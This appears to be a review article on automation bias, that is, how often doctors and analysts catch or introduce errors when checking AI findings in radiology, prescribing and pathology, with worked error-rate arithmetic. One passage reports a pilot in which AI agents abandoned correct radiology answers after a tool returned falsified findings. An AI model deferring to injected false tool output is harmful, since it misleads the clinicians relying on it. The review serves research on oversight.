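# How Well Clinicians and Analysts Correct AI Intermediate Findings

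## What counts as correcting an AI's intermediate finding, and how is it measured?

Many of the AI systems that professionals use produce an intermediate result, such as a mark on an X-ray, a cell count, an organ outline, a borrower's risk score or a draft note, and a person decides what to do with it. Hospitals, banks and government agencies treat that person as a safeguard who will notice and fix the AI's errors. Psychologists began to test this assumption with flight simulators in the 1990s, and medical researchers have since tested it with doctors, nurses and students. In these experiments, people fix some wrong outputs, leave many uncorrected, and occasionally change a right output to a wrong one.

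### Intermediate findings and final decisions

An intermediate finding is an AI output that is used in a later judgement or processing step and is not itself the final decision. In imaging, software draws a box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. In pathology, a program reports that 30% of the tumour cells in a sample carry a certain marker, and an oncologist uses the percentage to help choose a drug. In lending, a model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 12%, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. In intelligence work, image software labels a vehicle in a satellite photograph as a missile launcher, and an analyst uses the label to help assess what a foreign army is doing.

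Some AI comes much closer to making the final decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its reading at the point of care. Expert correction does not arise in that setting because it requires someone to review the output before it affects the outcome.

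When detection software marks nothing on a scan, that also counts as a finding, because the radiologist can take it to mean that the scan shows nothing abnormal, which may be wrong.

A correction takes several steps, and each can fail. To correct the tumour-cell percentage, for example, the pathologist has to look at the slide as well as the number and notice that the program counted inflamed tissue as tumour. She then has to decide that she is right and the program is wrong, change the 30% to, say, 10%, and make sure the oncologist acts on the new figure. A failure at any step results in the same wrong treatment, so a study that records only the end result cannot show which step failed.

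Checking also takes effort, and the amount varies enormously from one kind of finding to another. A pilot can check a warning light against a gauge in a second, but a pathologist who wants to be sure of a cell count has to count again, which is the work the software was supposed to save. This effort helps explain why people so often leave good evidence in front of them unexamined.

### From cockpits to prescriptions

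The field's vocabulary comes from aviation. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline-type pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and used the term for errors people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information themselves. For AI findings, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, against other available evidence. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the software marks a harmless shadow and the radiologist recalls a healthy woman. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing something because the software did not flag it.

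To find out whether automation causes such errors or merely fails to prevent them, researchers must compare people who use it with people who do the same task without it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment that made this comparison. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

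Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauge that contradicted them was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid was usually right.

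The same report tested remedies on another 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, nor did telling students that they must check or giving the pilot a second crew member. Only a lesson about omission and commission errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors, from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

Results from students in a cubicle may not apply to airline crews, and the balance between omission and commission errors varies widely. Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, which includes a systematic review of 74 studies, cites a 1997 aviation experiment that found a 55% omission error rate and no commission errors.

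In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was plainly dangerous for them. The software warned about that drug in a third of the scenarios, offered no checking in another third, and in the rest failed to flag it and raised a false alarm about a safe drug. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that the system's built-in drug reference was the authority.

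With no software checking, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the drug, the students missed it in 77.8% of scenarios, more often than with no software. When the software raised a false alarm, they left out the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% with no software. Longer drug lists and interruptions made no measurable difference to either error.

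One explanation for why people follow a cue that the evidence contradicts is that they stop before looking at the evidence, which Skitka calls a short-circuited analysis. Another is that they look but give the machine's cue more weight than the gauge reading. Lyell and colleagues point to a third possibility, that people look at the information without taking it in. This was reported in studies where people had called up all the information they needed and still made the commission error. If such errors are common, a log showing that a doctor opened the right page is very weak evidence that the doctor checked.

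Workload also matters, though researchers have disagreed about how. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the related problem of complacency, or reduced vigilance, when several tasks compete for attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed later evidence and found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis whose supporting evidence took a lot of work to check. The second result matters more for intermediate findings because it implies that a radiologist with only one scan to read can still show the bias.

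Correction is harder to define when the finding is a number, because people tend to adjust a number instead of rejecting it. An expert who lowers a wrong risk score from 87 to 70 when the true score is 20 has changed the finding but not corrected it. Anchoring is the influence of a number or opinion seen first on later judgements. The 2026 study *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* is designed around this effect. Teachers assess a paper that comes with a detection score of either 7% or 87% "AI content", so any gap between their judgements can reveal the score's influence.

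*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces automation bias to the user, the design of the system and the organisation around it. To illustrate the organisation's role, it compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. It describes the Army as relying more on the machine and the Navy as relying more on people, and finds that each practice led to harm. The AEGIS case shows that an expert can also be wrong to distrust the machine, so any measure of correction has to count such errors.

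### The arithmetic of review

Three quantities describe what review does to a batch of findings.

- The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of AI findings that are wrong.
- The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong AI findings that the expert changes to a right answer. Changing one wrong answer into another does not count.
- The false-overturn rate, *f*, is the share of right AI findings that the expert changes to a wrong answer.

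After review, two sorts of error remain. Of the wrong findings, a share 1 − *c* survives, which makes *e*(1 − *c*) of the whole batch. Of the right findings, which are 1 − *e* of the batch, the expert spoils a share *f*. Together:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if it removes more errors than it adds, that is, if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives the break-even point:

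*e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*)

Below that value, review adds more errors than it removes. This applies to one finding and one reviewer. When an AI works through many steps, the remaining errors can also compound.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 findings, 100 of them wrong, and an expert corrects half of the wrong ones but introduces errors into 5% of the right ones. Fifty of the original errors remain and the expert adds 45 new ones, so review only reduces the total from 100 to 95. If the AI improves until only 50 findings are wrong, 25 of those errors remain and the expert adds 47 or 48, so review raises the total from 50 to about 73. At these rates, review reduces the number of errors only when more than about 9.1% (0.05/0.55) of the AI's findings are wrong.

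| Wrong findings per 1,000 | Errors that survive review | Errors that review adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 50 | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 49.5 | 54.5 |

As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the error rate after review falls toward its minimum, *f*, here 5%. Small changes in *f* therefore have a large effect. If the same expert spoiled 1% of right findings instead of 5%, the total errors in the case of 100 wrong findings would drop to 59, and the break-even point would fall to about 2%. Studies that report only how many AI errors people catch omit *f*, so readers can't tell whether review reduced the total number of errors.

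In the prescribing experiment, students prescribed the safe drug in 35.7% of scenarios with a false alarm (a catch rate) and overrode the alert in 8.3% of scenarios with a correct one (a false-overturn rate). By a rough calculation from these figures, their judgement would do better than following every alert only if more than about 19% of alerts were false.

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If an average AI error that the expert catches would have done *w* times the harm of an average error that the expert introduces, review is worthwhile when *wec* exceeds (1 − *e*)*f*. With *w* at 10 and the rates of the first example, the break-even AI error rate drops from 9.1% to about 1%. A radiologist who catches a few cancers the AI missed but also causes some needless follow-up scans may be doing what the hospital wants, even if the total number of errors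 goes up.

An institution's records of overrides are also not enough to determine *c* and *f*, because an override is any human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, rightly or wrongly. In the first example, the expert changes 95 of 1,000 findings. Fifty of those changes repair errors and 45 damage correct findings, but they look the same in the log.

*c* and *f* may also change as *e* changes. Several of the studies in Goddard's review found more complacency with aids that were highly but not perfectly reliable, and some found that people performed better with a less reliable one. In Skitka's flight experiment, participants who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although one sentence in the report states the opposite relationship. Experts may well check a more accurate AI less carefully. They would then catch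 a smaller share of its errors, and probably spoil a smaller share of its right answers too. If the number of wrong findings halves to 50 while *c* falls to 30% and *f* to 2%, 35 errors survive and review adds 19. The total of 54 is much better than 73 but still slightly worse than the 50 there would be without review. The direction of the net effect can't be worked out without data, and rates measured with a bad AI do not carry over to a good one.

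### Why published rates do not line up

The most common mistake is using the wrong denominator. Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each. The doctors chose a drug, saw advice that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. The advice helped overall, raising the number of right answers from 262 to 303 out of 520. Of the 258 answers that were wrong at first, 68 became right, and of the 262 that were right at first, 27 became wrong.

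Those 27 cases give very different rates depending on the denominator. They are 5.2% of all 520 cases, 17.3% of the 156 cases in which the advice was wrong, and 28.4% of the 95 switches that changed whether the answer was right. A doctor who was already wrong before seeing the advice had no right answer to give up, so the rate can also be calculated without those cases. If the doctors started out right as often in the wrong-advice cases as in the whole set, about 79 of the 156 remain, and the 27 are roughly a third of those. Comparable studies in the same review report between 6% and 11% of all cases, but few report how often the aid was wrong, so most of their figures can't be converted to a share of wrong-advice cases.

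A wrong final answer also doesn't prove that the AI caused the error. Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments in which some participants saw erroneous computer output and others worked without it. The first group made errors in 54% of cases and the second in 42%, a risk ratio of 1.26. Most of the errors in the first group would probably have happened anyway. Without the second group, researchers would have attributed all of them to automation bias. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies had compared their results with such a control.

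The opposite mistake is to credit people with resisting a finding they never saw. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) shows how this happens in a small pilot on AI agents, not clinicians. The agents answered a question about a radiology image and could then call an analysis tool, which returned a false finding. The researchers counted only cases that the agent had first answered correctly, the strictest denominator available. One model gave up its correct answer in three of 15 such cases (20%). But it had never called the tool in seven of the 15, and the researchers had scored those as successes. Among the eight cases in which it received the false finding, the rate was 37.5%. A radiologist who never opens the AI's overlay will likewise appear to have caught its errors. In practice, ignoring the overlay differs from correcting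 an error because the radiologist also gets no benefit from the AI's correct findings.

Most figures in this literature come from reader studies, in which several experts judge the same cases, often with and without AI. Researchers usually plant errors to see whether reviewers find them. This lets them control the number and kind of errors, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a real system makes. Lyell and colleagues chose errors that were unambiguous and dangerous. Roy and colleagues reversed the true answer, which they acknowledge is less realistic. A real system's errors can also be easy to dismiss. One study in Goddard's review found no automation bias, mostly because the software's false alarms fell on features unlike those that mislead human readers.

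Planted errors are also far more frequent than errors in practice. In an experiment with 27 radiologists that Roy and colleagues summarise, 12 of 40 mammograms carried a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Cancer is rare in everyday screening. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found it in 6.4 of every 1,000 women. Each reader would need thousands of cases to meet errors at close to their natural rate, so researchers include a higher proportion of errors. Readers who meet a wrong suggestion every few minutes may become more suspicious than they would be in their normal work.

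Study participants also know they are being observed, which may make them more careful than usual, while the absence of a real patient may make them less careful. Goddard suggests that doctors who took the online test at a quiet moment may have followed wrong advice less often than they would have in a busy clinic. Few doctors answered the invitation, and those who did may not have been typical.

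Researchers often write the advice themselves and present it as a computer's, which lets them decide exactly when it is wrong. One such study, summarized by Roy and colleagues, labelled the same human-written advice as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy regardless of the label. This gives the method some support, since the label seems to matter less than the content, but it also means that such studies may be measuring how people take advice in general. They also cannot reproduce months of working with a particular system and learning how it behaves. Sánchez ranks simulated reading experiments as a "signal", a level below demonstrated effects, and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

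Calculating *c* and *f* requires knowing the right answer, which is a reasonable assumption for a biopsy-proven cancer. For the exact edge of a tumour, or the best drug for an elderly patient with four illnesses, the reference answer is the opinion of a few other experts, who may count a reviewer's valid correction as a false overturn.

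## How often do radiologists correct wrong AI findings?

In most reader studies, radiologists corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong AI findings they were shown, but in one live breast-screening programme, readers dismissed nearly all of the extra cases that the AI flagged. Part of this difference comes from the kind of error, because a false mark on a healthy scan gives the radiologist something to check and a missed tumour does not. The rate also depends on how well the radiologist would have read the scan without AI.

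### Wrong categories on mammograms

Sánchez considers a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Doctors use the BI-RADS category to decide what to do next, though it is not a diagnosis, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

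Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
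| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, but still missed more than half. Suggested categories that were too high clearly swayed less experienced readers more. The study's measure of how far they pulled the ratings was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Thomas Dratsch told RSNA that the team had expected the less experienced readers to be swayed and was surprised that the experts were too.

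The middle column implies that radiologists replaced about a fifth of the right suggestions with a wrong rating. Someone who copied all 40 suggestions would have been right 70% of the time. By a rough calculation from the table, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced about 71%, so even the experts barely improved on the suggestions. The calculation probably understates their skill a little, because radiologists often differ by one category on the same image, and it counts every such difference from the reference answer as an error.

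The experiment did not include readings of the same mammograms without AI, so some of the errors may have come from hard cases rather than from the AI. But hard cases alone are unlikely to explain gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points.

### Cancers that the software missed

Researchers at the University of Nottingham had readers judge the same images with and without AI, and published the results in *Radiology* in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract of the same study, describes ten readers from England's National Health Service with a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial AI that scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100. In this study, Lunit marked every region that scored 10 or more.

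The software made these errors itself, but the researchers chose the cases so that errors would be common. The software marked the cancer in 26 cases and correctly left 6 healthy cases unmarked. It missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked a healthy woman's mammogram in another 14.

The AI missed 14 cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. On these cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. The catch rate for these AI errors was therefore 39%.

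On the 14 false alarms, the readers did better with the AI than without it. Their median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. They still wanted to recall about six in ten of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, although Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the improvement as a sign that radiologists handle false marks well. Without the AI, the readers had wanted to recall about eight in ten, so these images evidently mislead people as well as software.

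*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows a normal mammogram on which the AI made three false marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on this image when they read it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. A low score beside a suspicious area may have reassured readers, which could partly explain the drop.

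The order of the readings could also explain these results, because every reader worked unaided first and with the AI second. If readers had become generally more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is the pattern in both sets of AI errors. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI did mark would help separate the two explanations, since a general reluctance would have lowered that too.

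The eye-tracking results are statistically significant but small. When the AI had missed the cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 when they read unaided. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no AI marks, so the difference is about one fixation per case. In the false-alarm cases, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms.

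Taib and colleagues, as quoted by Hall, interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. They found no change in gaze when the AI's suggestions were right, which suggests that the AI's errors contributed to the lower rate. However, a fixation rate averaged over a whole image cannot show whether a reader never looked at the tumour or looked at it and judged it harmless. Missing a cancer could also have lowered the fixation rate, because a reader who has noticed nothing suspicious has less reason to pause. Distinguishing these possibilities would require data on how long each reader looked at each tumour, and on whether the readers whose gaze changed most also missed the most cancers.

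One fewer fixation is unlikely by itself to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they would otherwise have found, so Pesapane overstates the evidence in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* by writing that the eye-tracking "explained the mechanism".

A narrower search is not always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Concentrating on the marked areas saves effort when the marks are in the right places, but it raises the risk of missing a tumour elsewhere.

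The Nottingham readers had little experience of working with AI, and the study tested only one product. After months of use, radiologists might learn where the software fails, or they might trust it more. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warns in an editorial on the study that readers who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update to the AI or the mammography machine makes the AI perform worse.

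### False alarms on brain scans

In a small study of brain aneurysms, experience seemed to protect radiologists against false alarms better than the mammography experiments suggest. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a severe stroke. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with a commercial AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. They read some scans with the AI first and others without it first, so the study avoids the Nottingham design's problem with reading order.

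Ten of the scans had a false alarm, typically on a harmless loop or widening of an artery. The researchers first showed the readers five correct examples to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. The readers then rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

Three readers at each level of experience rated ten places that the AI had wrongly marked, so each group gave 30 ratings without the AI and 30 with it. The inexperienced readers gave 19 ratings of certainly normal without the AI but only seven with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a drop that could be due to chance, and the very experienced readers gave 19 both times.

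A diagnosis stays correct when a reader moves from "certainly not" to "likely not", so a study that recorded only yes or no would have missed the change. The change can still affect the patient. Inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for nine of the 30 harmless places without the AI and for 21 with it.

The same inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. The share of patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop was not statistically significant. A hospital might well accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer aneurysms, since a missed aneurysm is more likely to kill a patient than an extra scan is. But in ordinary use, most of the AI's marks would be false alarms. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine patients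 flagged by a typical system would have one.

A radiologist who recognises a false alarm may still recommend follow-up. Two readers said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to order it for a place the AI had marked, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Many readers also assumed that the makers had tuned the software to find every aneurysm, and so worried little about what it might miss. The study did not test cases in which the AI missed an aneurysm, where that assumption would do the most harm.

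A breast-imaging experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* found a smaller effect of experience than the aneurysm study did. When the AI gave standard advice without a heatmap, the least experienced readers showed automation bias in 41.7% of readings and the most experienced in 30.0%. The aneurysm study had only three very experienced readers, so their apparent immunity may partly reflect who happened to take part.

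### Why being right about the AI's errors is not the same as correcting them

In a study of children's fractures, radiologists were right in 76 (88%) of the 86 cases in which most of them disagreed with the AI. They gave those answers before seeing the AI's findings, so the 88% does not measure how often they correct the AI's errors.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) used 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. Old breaks and deformities make new fractures hard to spot, and the commercial AI had not been specifically trained on children with the condition. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging first marked the fractures without the AI, then marked the same images again at least eight weeks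 later with its output available.

The 86 disagreements are the cases in which at least five of the seven radiologists, working unaided in the first round, gave a different answer from the AI's. The figure therefore measures how often a clear majority of radiologists did better than the AI when both worked independently. It leaves out every AI error on which the radiologists were divided or made the same mistake. Its denominator also includes ten cases in which the AI was right.

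The AI made 142 errors, missing 80 of the 206 fractures and marking 62 that were not there. The 76 cases make up 54% of those errors, which is the share that a majority of specialists would have been equipped to correct. This figure does not measure whether they would have kept their own answers after seeing the AI's.

In the second round, the average radiologist found 159 fractures with the AI, while the AI alone found 126. The radiologist must therefore have found at least 33 (41%) of the 80 fractures the AI missed. The true rate could be much higher, because the radiologist may also have rejected some of the AI's correct marks.

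Radiologists' changes between rounds show that the AI's marks were good evidence of a fracture, but the absence of a mark was poor evidence that a bone was intact. On average, each radiologist added about 14 marks where the AI had marked a fracture, and about 13 of them were correct. Each also withdrew about 35 marks where the AI had marked nothing, but only 19 of those withdrawals were correct. The other 16 removed marks from real fractures. Radiologists followed the AI's omissions often enough that the share of individual fractures they found fell from 79.9% to 77.1%.

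The specialist radiologists still became more accurate overall with the AI's help. The share of examinations in which they correctly said whether any fracture was present rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, although the AI alone was right in only 74.8%. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, because the specialists had tended to report too many fractures and the AI too few. As in the Nottingham study, the unaided round always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

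These specialists were better than the AI, which presumably made it easier for them to overrule it. The readers in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* were weaker than the AI. They scored 68.9% alone and 90.0% with its help on a standard measure of how well they told abnormal images from normal ones, on which guessing scores 50%. The AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and the readers corrected 30% of its missed abnormalities and 24% of its false alarms. These low rates are understandable, because readers who are much weaker than the AI will do better on average by following it and have little independent knowledge with which to recognise its errors.

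### Second readers in Strasbourg

Most of these studies don't compare how well radiologists correct an AI with how well they correct a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Strasbourg University Hospital. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In this study, either a radiologist or an AI did the first reading, and the researchers measured how the second reader responded to it.

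The images came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and Breast-SlimView, a commercial AI, served as first readers. Four other radiologists each read all 220 cases as second readers. For each second reader, a computer randomly assigned half of the cases to an AI first reading and half to a human one. It also randomized whether the second reader was told the source. All first readers' marks appeared as identical boxes, so their appearance did not reveal the source. The second reader could accept a mark, dismiss it or add a new one, and this decision was final.

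Counting each breast separately gives 1,760 double readings. The following counts combine human and AI first readings.

| First reader's result | Readings | Changed by the second reader | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 38.5% |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 | 49.0% |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 | 4.1% |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | 55 | 5.5% |

The second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, a catch rate of 47.8%. They changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones, a false-overturn rate of 5.2%. Review reduced the number of errors from 446 to 301, or from 25.3% of readings to 17.1%. At these rates, according to the break-even formula, review reduces total errors only if the first reader is wrong in more than about 9.8% of cases.

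The second reading reduced false alarms much more than missed cancers. False alarms fell by 35%, from 394 to 256. Missed cancers fell only from 52 to 45, because the second readers found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found. The net gain of seven cancers in 368 readings of cancerous breasts is modest if the second reading is mainly meant to prevent missed cancers.

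The same rates would make a very accurate first reading worse. The most specific of the five radiologists wrongly flagged 3.2% of healthy breasts. If second readers dismissed 49% of those false alarms but wrongly flagged 5.5% of the healthy breasts that this radiologist had cleared, the share of healthy breasts flagged would rise to about 7%. A second reader who knew that the first was so reliable would probably intervene less.

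These rates are also approximate because the paper's separate accuracy figures for the AI (74.0%) and the radiologists (84.5%) imply that about 21% of first readings were wrong, not 25.3%. The paper does not explain the difference.

Second readers were much more likely to dismiss some kinds of false alarm than others. They corrected 29 of 46 false alarms on large benign calcium deposits (63%), 81 of 177 on small benign ones (46%), and only 9 of 42 on benign masses (21%). Large calcium deposits usually look distinctive and harmless, whereas a benign mass can look very much like a cancer. The overall share of an AI product's mistakes that radiologists catch therefore depends heavily on which mistakes it makes. If an update removed the obvious false alarms and left those on masses, the catch rate would fall even though the software had improved and the radiologists had not changed.

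### Did the radiologists trust the AI less than a colleague?

Sossavi and colleagues report that the correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when second readers were told who had made the first reading. They define this rate as the share of cases in which the second reader corrected an error by the first. Because the denominator includes cases with no error, neither figure is the share of errors caught. The two percentages also cannot together cover the whole study, because the 213 corrections in the table are 12.1% of all 1,760 readings, which is lower than both.

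The reported test statistic fits 60 corrections in 440 readings without disclosure and 84 in 440 with it. Because 440 is a quarter of 1,760, these figures probably cover only AI first readings, half with the source disclosed and half without. The two percentages are still comparable because random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of errors. Disclosure therefore appears to have increased corrections by about 40%.

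Readers don't seem to have offset the extra corrections by changing many more right findings to wrong ones, because the odds that the final decision was right were 1.42 times as high with disclosure. For example, if 80% of decisions were right without disclosure, about 85% would be right with it. Second readers wrongly dismissed 13 cancers, seven with disclosure and six without.

The researchers also conclude that radiologists corrected the AI's errors more readily than those of other radiologists. In a statistical model that controlled for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a right final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. This contradicts the simple idea that people defer to machines more than to colleagues. Because the assignment was random, it is stronger evidence than a comparison between two separate studies.

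However, the model assumes that all wrong readings are equally hard to correct. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, because the researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and its specificity was 71.5% against their 84.5%. Some of those false alarms were on the large calcium deposits that second readers found easiest to dismiss. Radiologists would be less likely to make such mistakes, so their errors may have been harder to correct. If second readers also corrected more of the AI's errors than of the radiologists' when the source was concealed, this difference in difficulty would be a better explanation than distrust of the AI.

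Preparation may also have mattered, because the researchers had given every second reader a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures. Most people know less than that about a colleague's weaknesses. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the software.

Second readers' greater readiness to overrule the AI also led them to dismiss real cancers. The AI had found all 13 of the cancers they wrongly dismissed. Since about half of the first readings came from the AI, second readers rejected about 8% of its correct cancer findings and none of the radiologists'. Most of these tumours were small masses or faint asymmetries, which are easy to dismiss after a run of false alarms. In the final decision, 85.2% of cancers were found when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Overall accuracy was also lower when the AI read first, at 80.8%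 compared with 85.0%. The researchers estimate that in ordinary screening, where about six women in 1,000 have cancer, 208 in 1,000 would be recalled with the AI reading first and 168 with a radiologist.

### Dismissing flags in a live screening programme

The Strasbourg radiologists worked without each woman's earlier mammograms, which most screening programmes provide. An older image can quickly resolve doubt about a lump, because one that has looked the same for six years is unlikely to be cancer. The radiologists also saw far more cancers than a screening reader normally would, which probably made them more willing to accept the AI's marks.

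*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports results from the GEMINI study. In one part of the study, the AI flagged 1,345 women, 12.4% of those screened, for an additional review by senior readers. The readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. They dismissed the other 1,290 flags (96%). In more than half of the extra reviews, they dismissed the flag after looking at earlier mammograms. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds.

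Some of the 1,290 women may have had a cancer that showed up only later, so the dismissal rate may overstate how often readers correctly rejected the AI's flags. It is still far higher than in Nottingham and Strasbourg, where readers dismissed 39% and 49% of false alarms. The flags in GEMINI also came as a request for another look, whereas the Strasbourg readers saw the AI's marks when they first opened the images. The additional reviews covered only women the AI had flagged, so they could not correct cases where it had missed a cancer.

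## Do pathologists keep their own judgement when the AI is wrong?

Pathologists sometimes give up a right answer because the AI shows a wrong one. But in the two experiments that allow the comparison, most of the errors pathologists shared with the AI were ones they had also made without it. An expert who makes the same mistake as the AI sees no disagreement to investigate, so these errors are especially hard to correct.

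### A percentage that decides whether a test will work

A tumour sample also contains healthy cells. Before a laboratory tests the sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what share of its cells are tumour cells, because each molecular test needs a minimum amount of tumour DNA. For direct DNA sequencing, about 25% of the cells must be tumour cells. If the pathologist estimates 35% but the true share is 15%, the test may miss a mutation, and the oncologist may then choose the wrong treatment. An underestimate usually does less harm. The percentage is an intermediate finding because it helps determine whether the sample is fit for testing, and the treatment depends on the test result.

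The estimate is difficult because it depends on the number of cells, not the area they cover. Tumour cells are often much larger than the immune cells around them, so a sample can look mostly cancerous when most of its cells are not. Counting every cell would be more accurate but would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

Researchers at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage on 20 images of breast and colorectal tumours. All but three were qualified pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. They first worked without AI. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with an AI's percentage on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds. The AI was a working program, accurate on about half of the images and substantially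 wrong on the rest.

Three papers report this experiment. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) counts how often experts replaced a right answer with wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extends that analysis to anchoring, and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) looks at cases where the AI and the expert made similar mistakes. In all three, 31 experts started and 28 finished, and the two that break down the participants' ages and experience give identical figures, so the papers count as one study.

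### What the 7% automation-bias rate means

Rosbach and colleagues recorded automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line, but the AI's figure and the expert's estimate with the AI were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of all 560 estimates that the experts made with the AI (28 experts times 20 images), or 6.8%.

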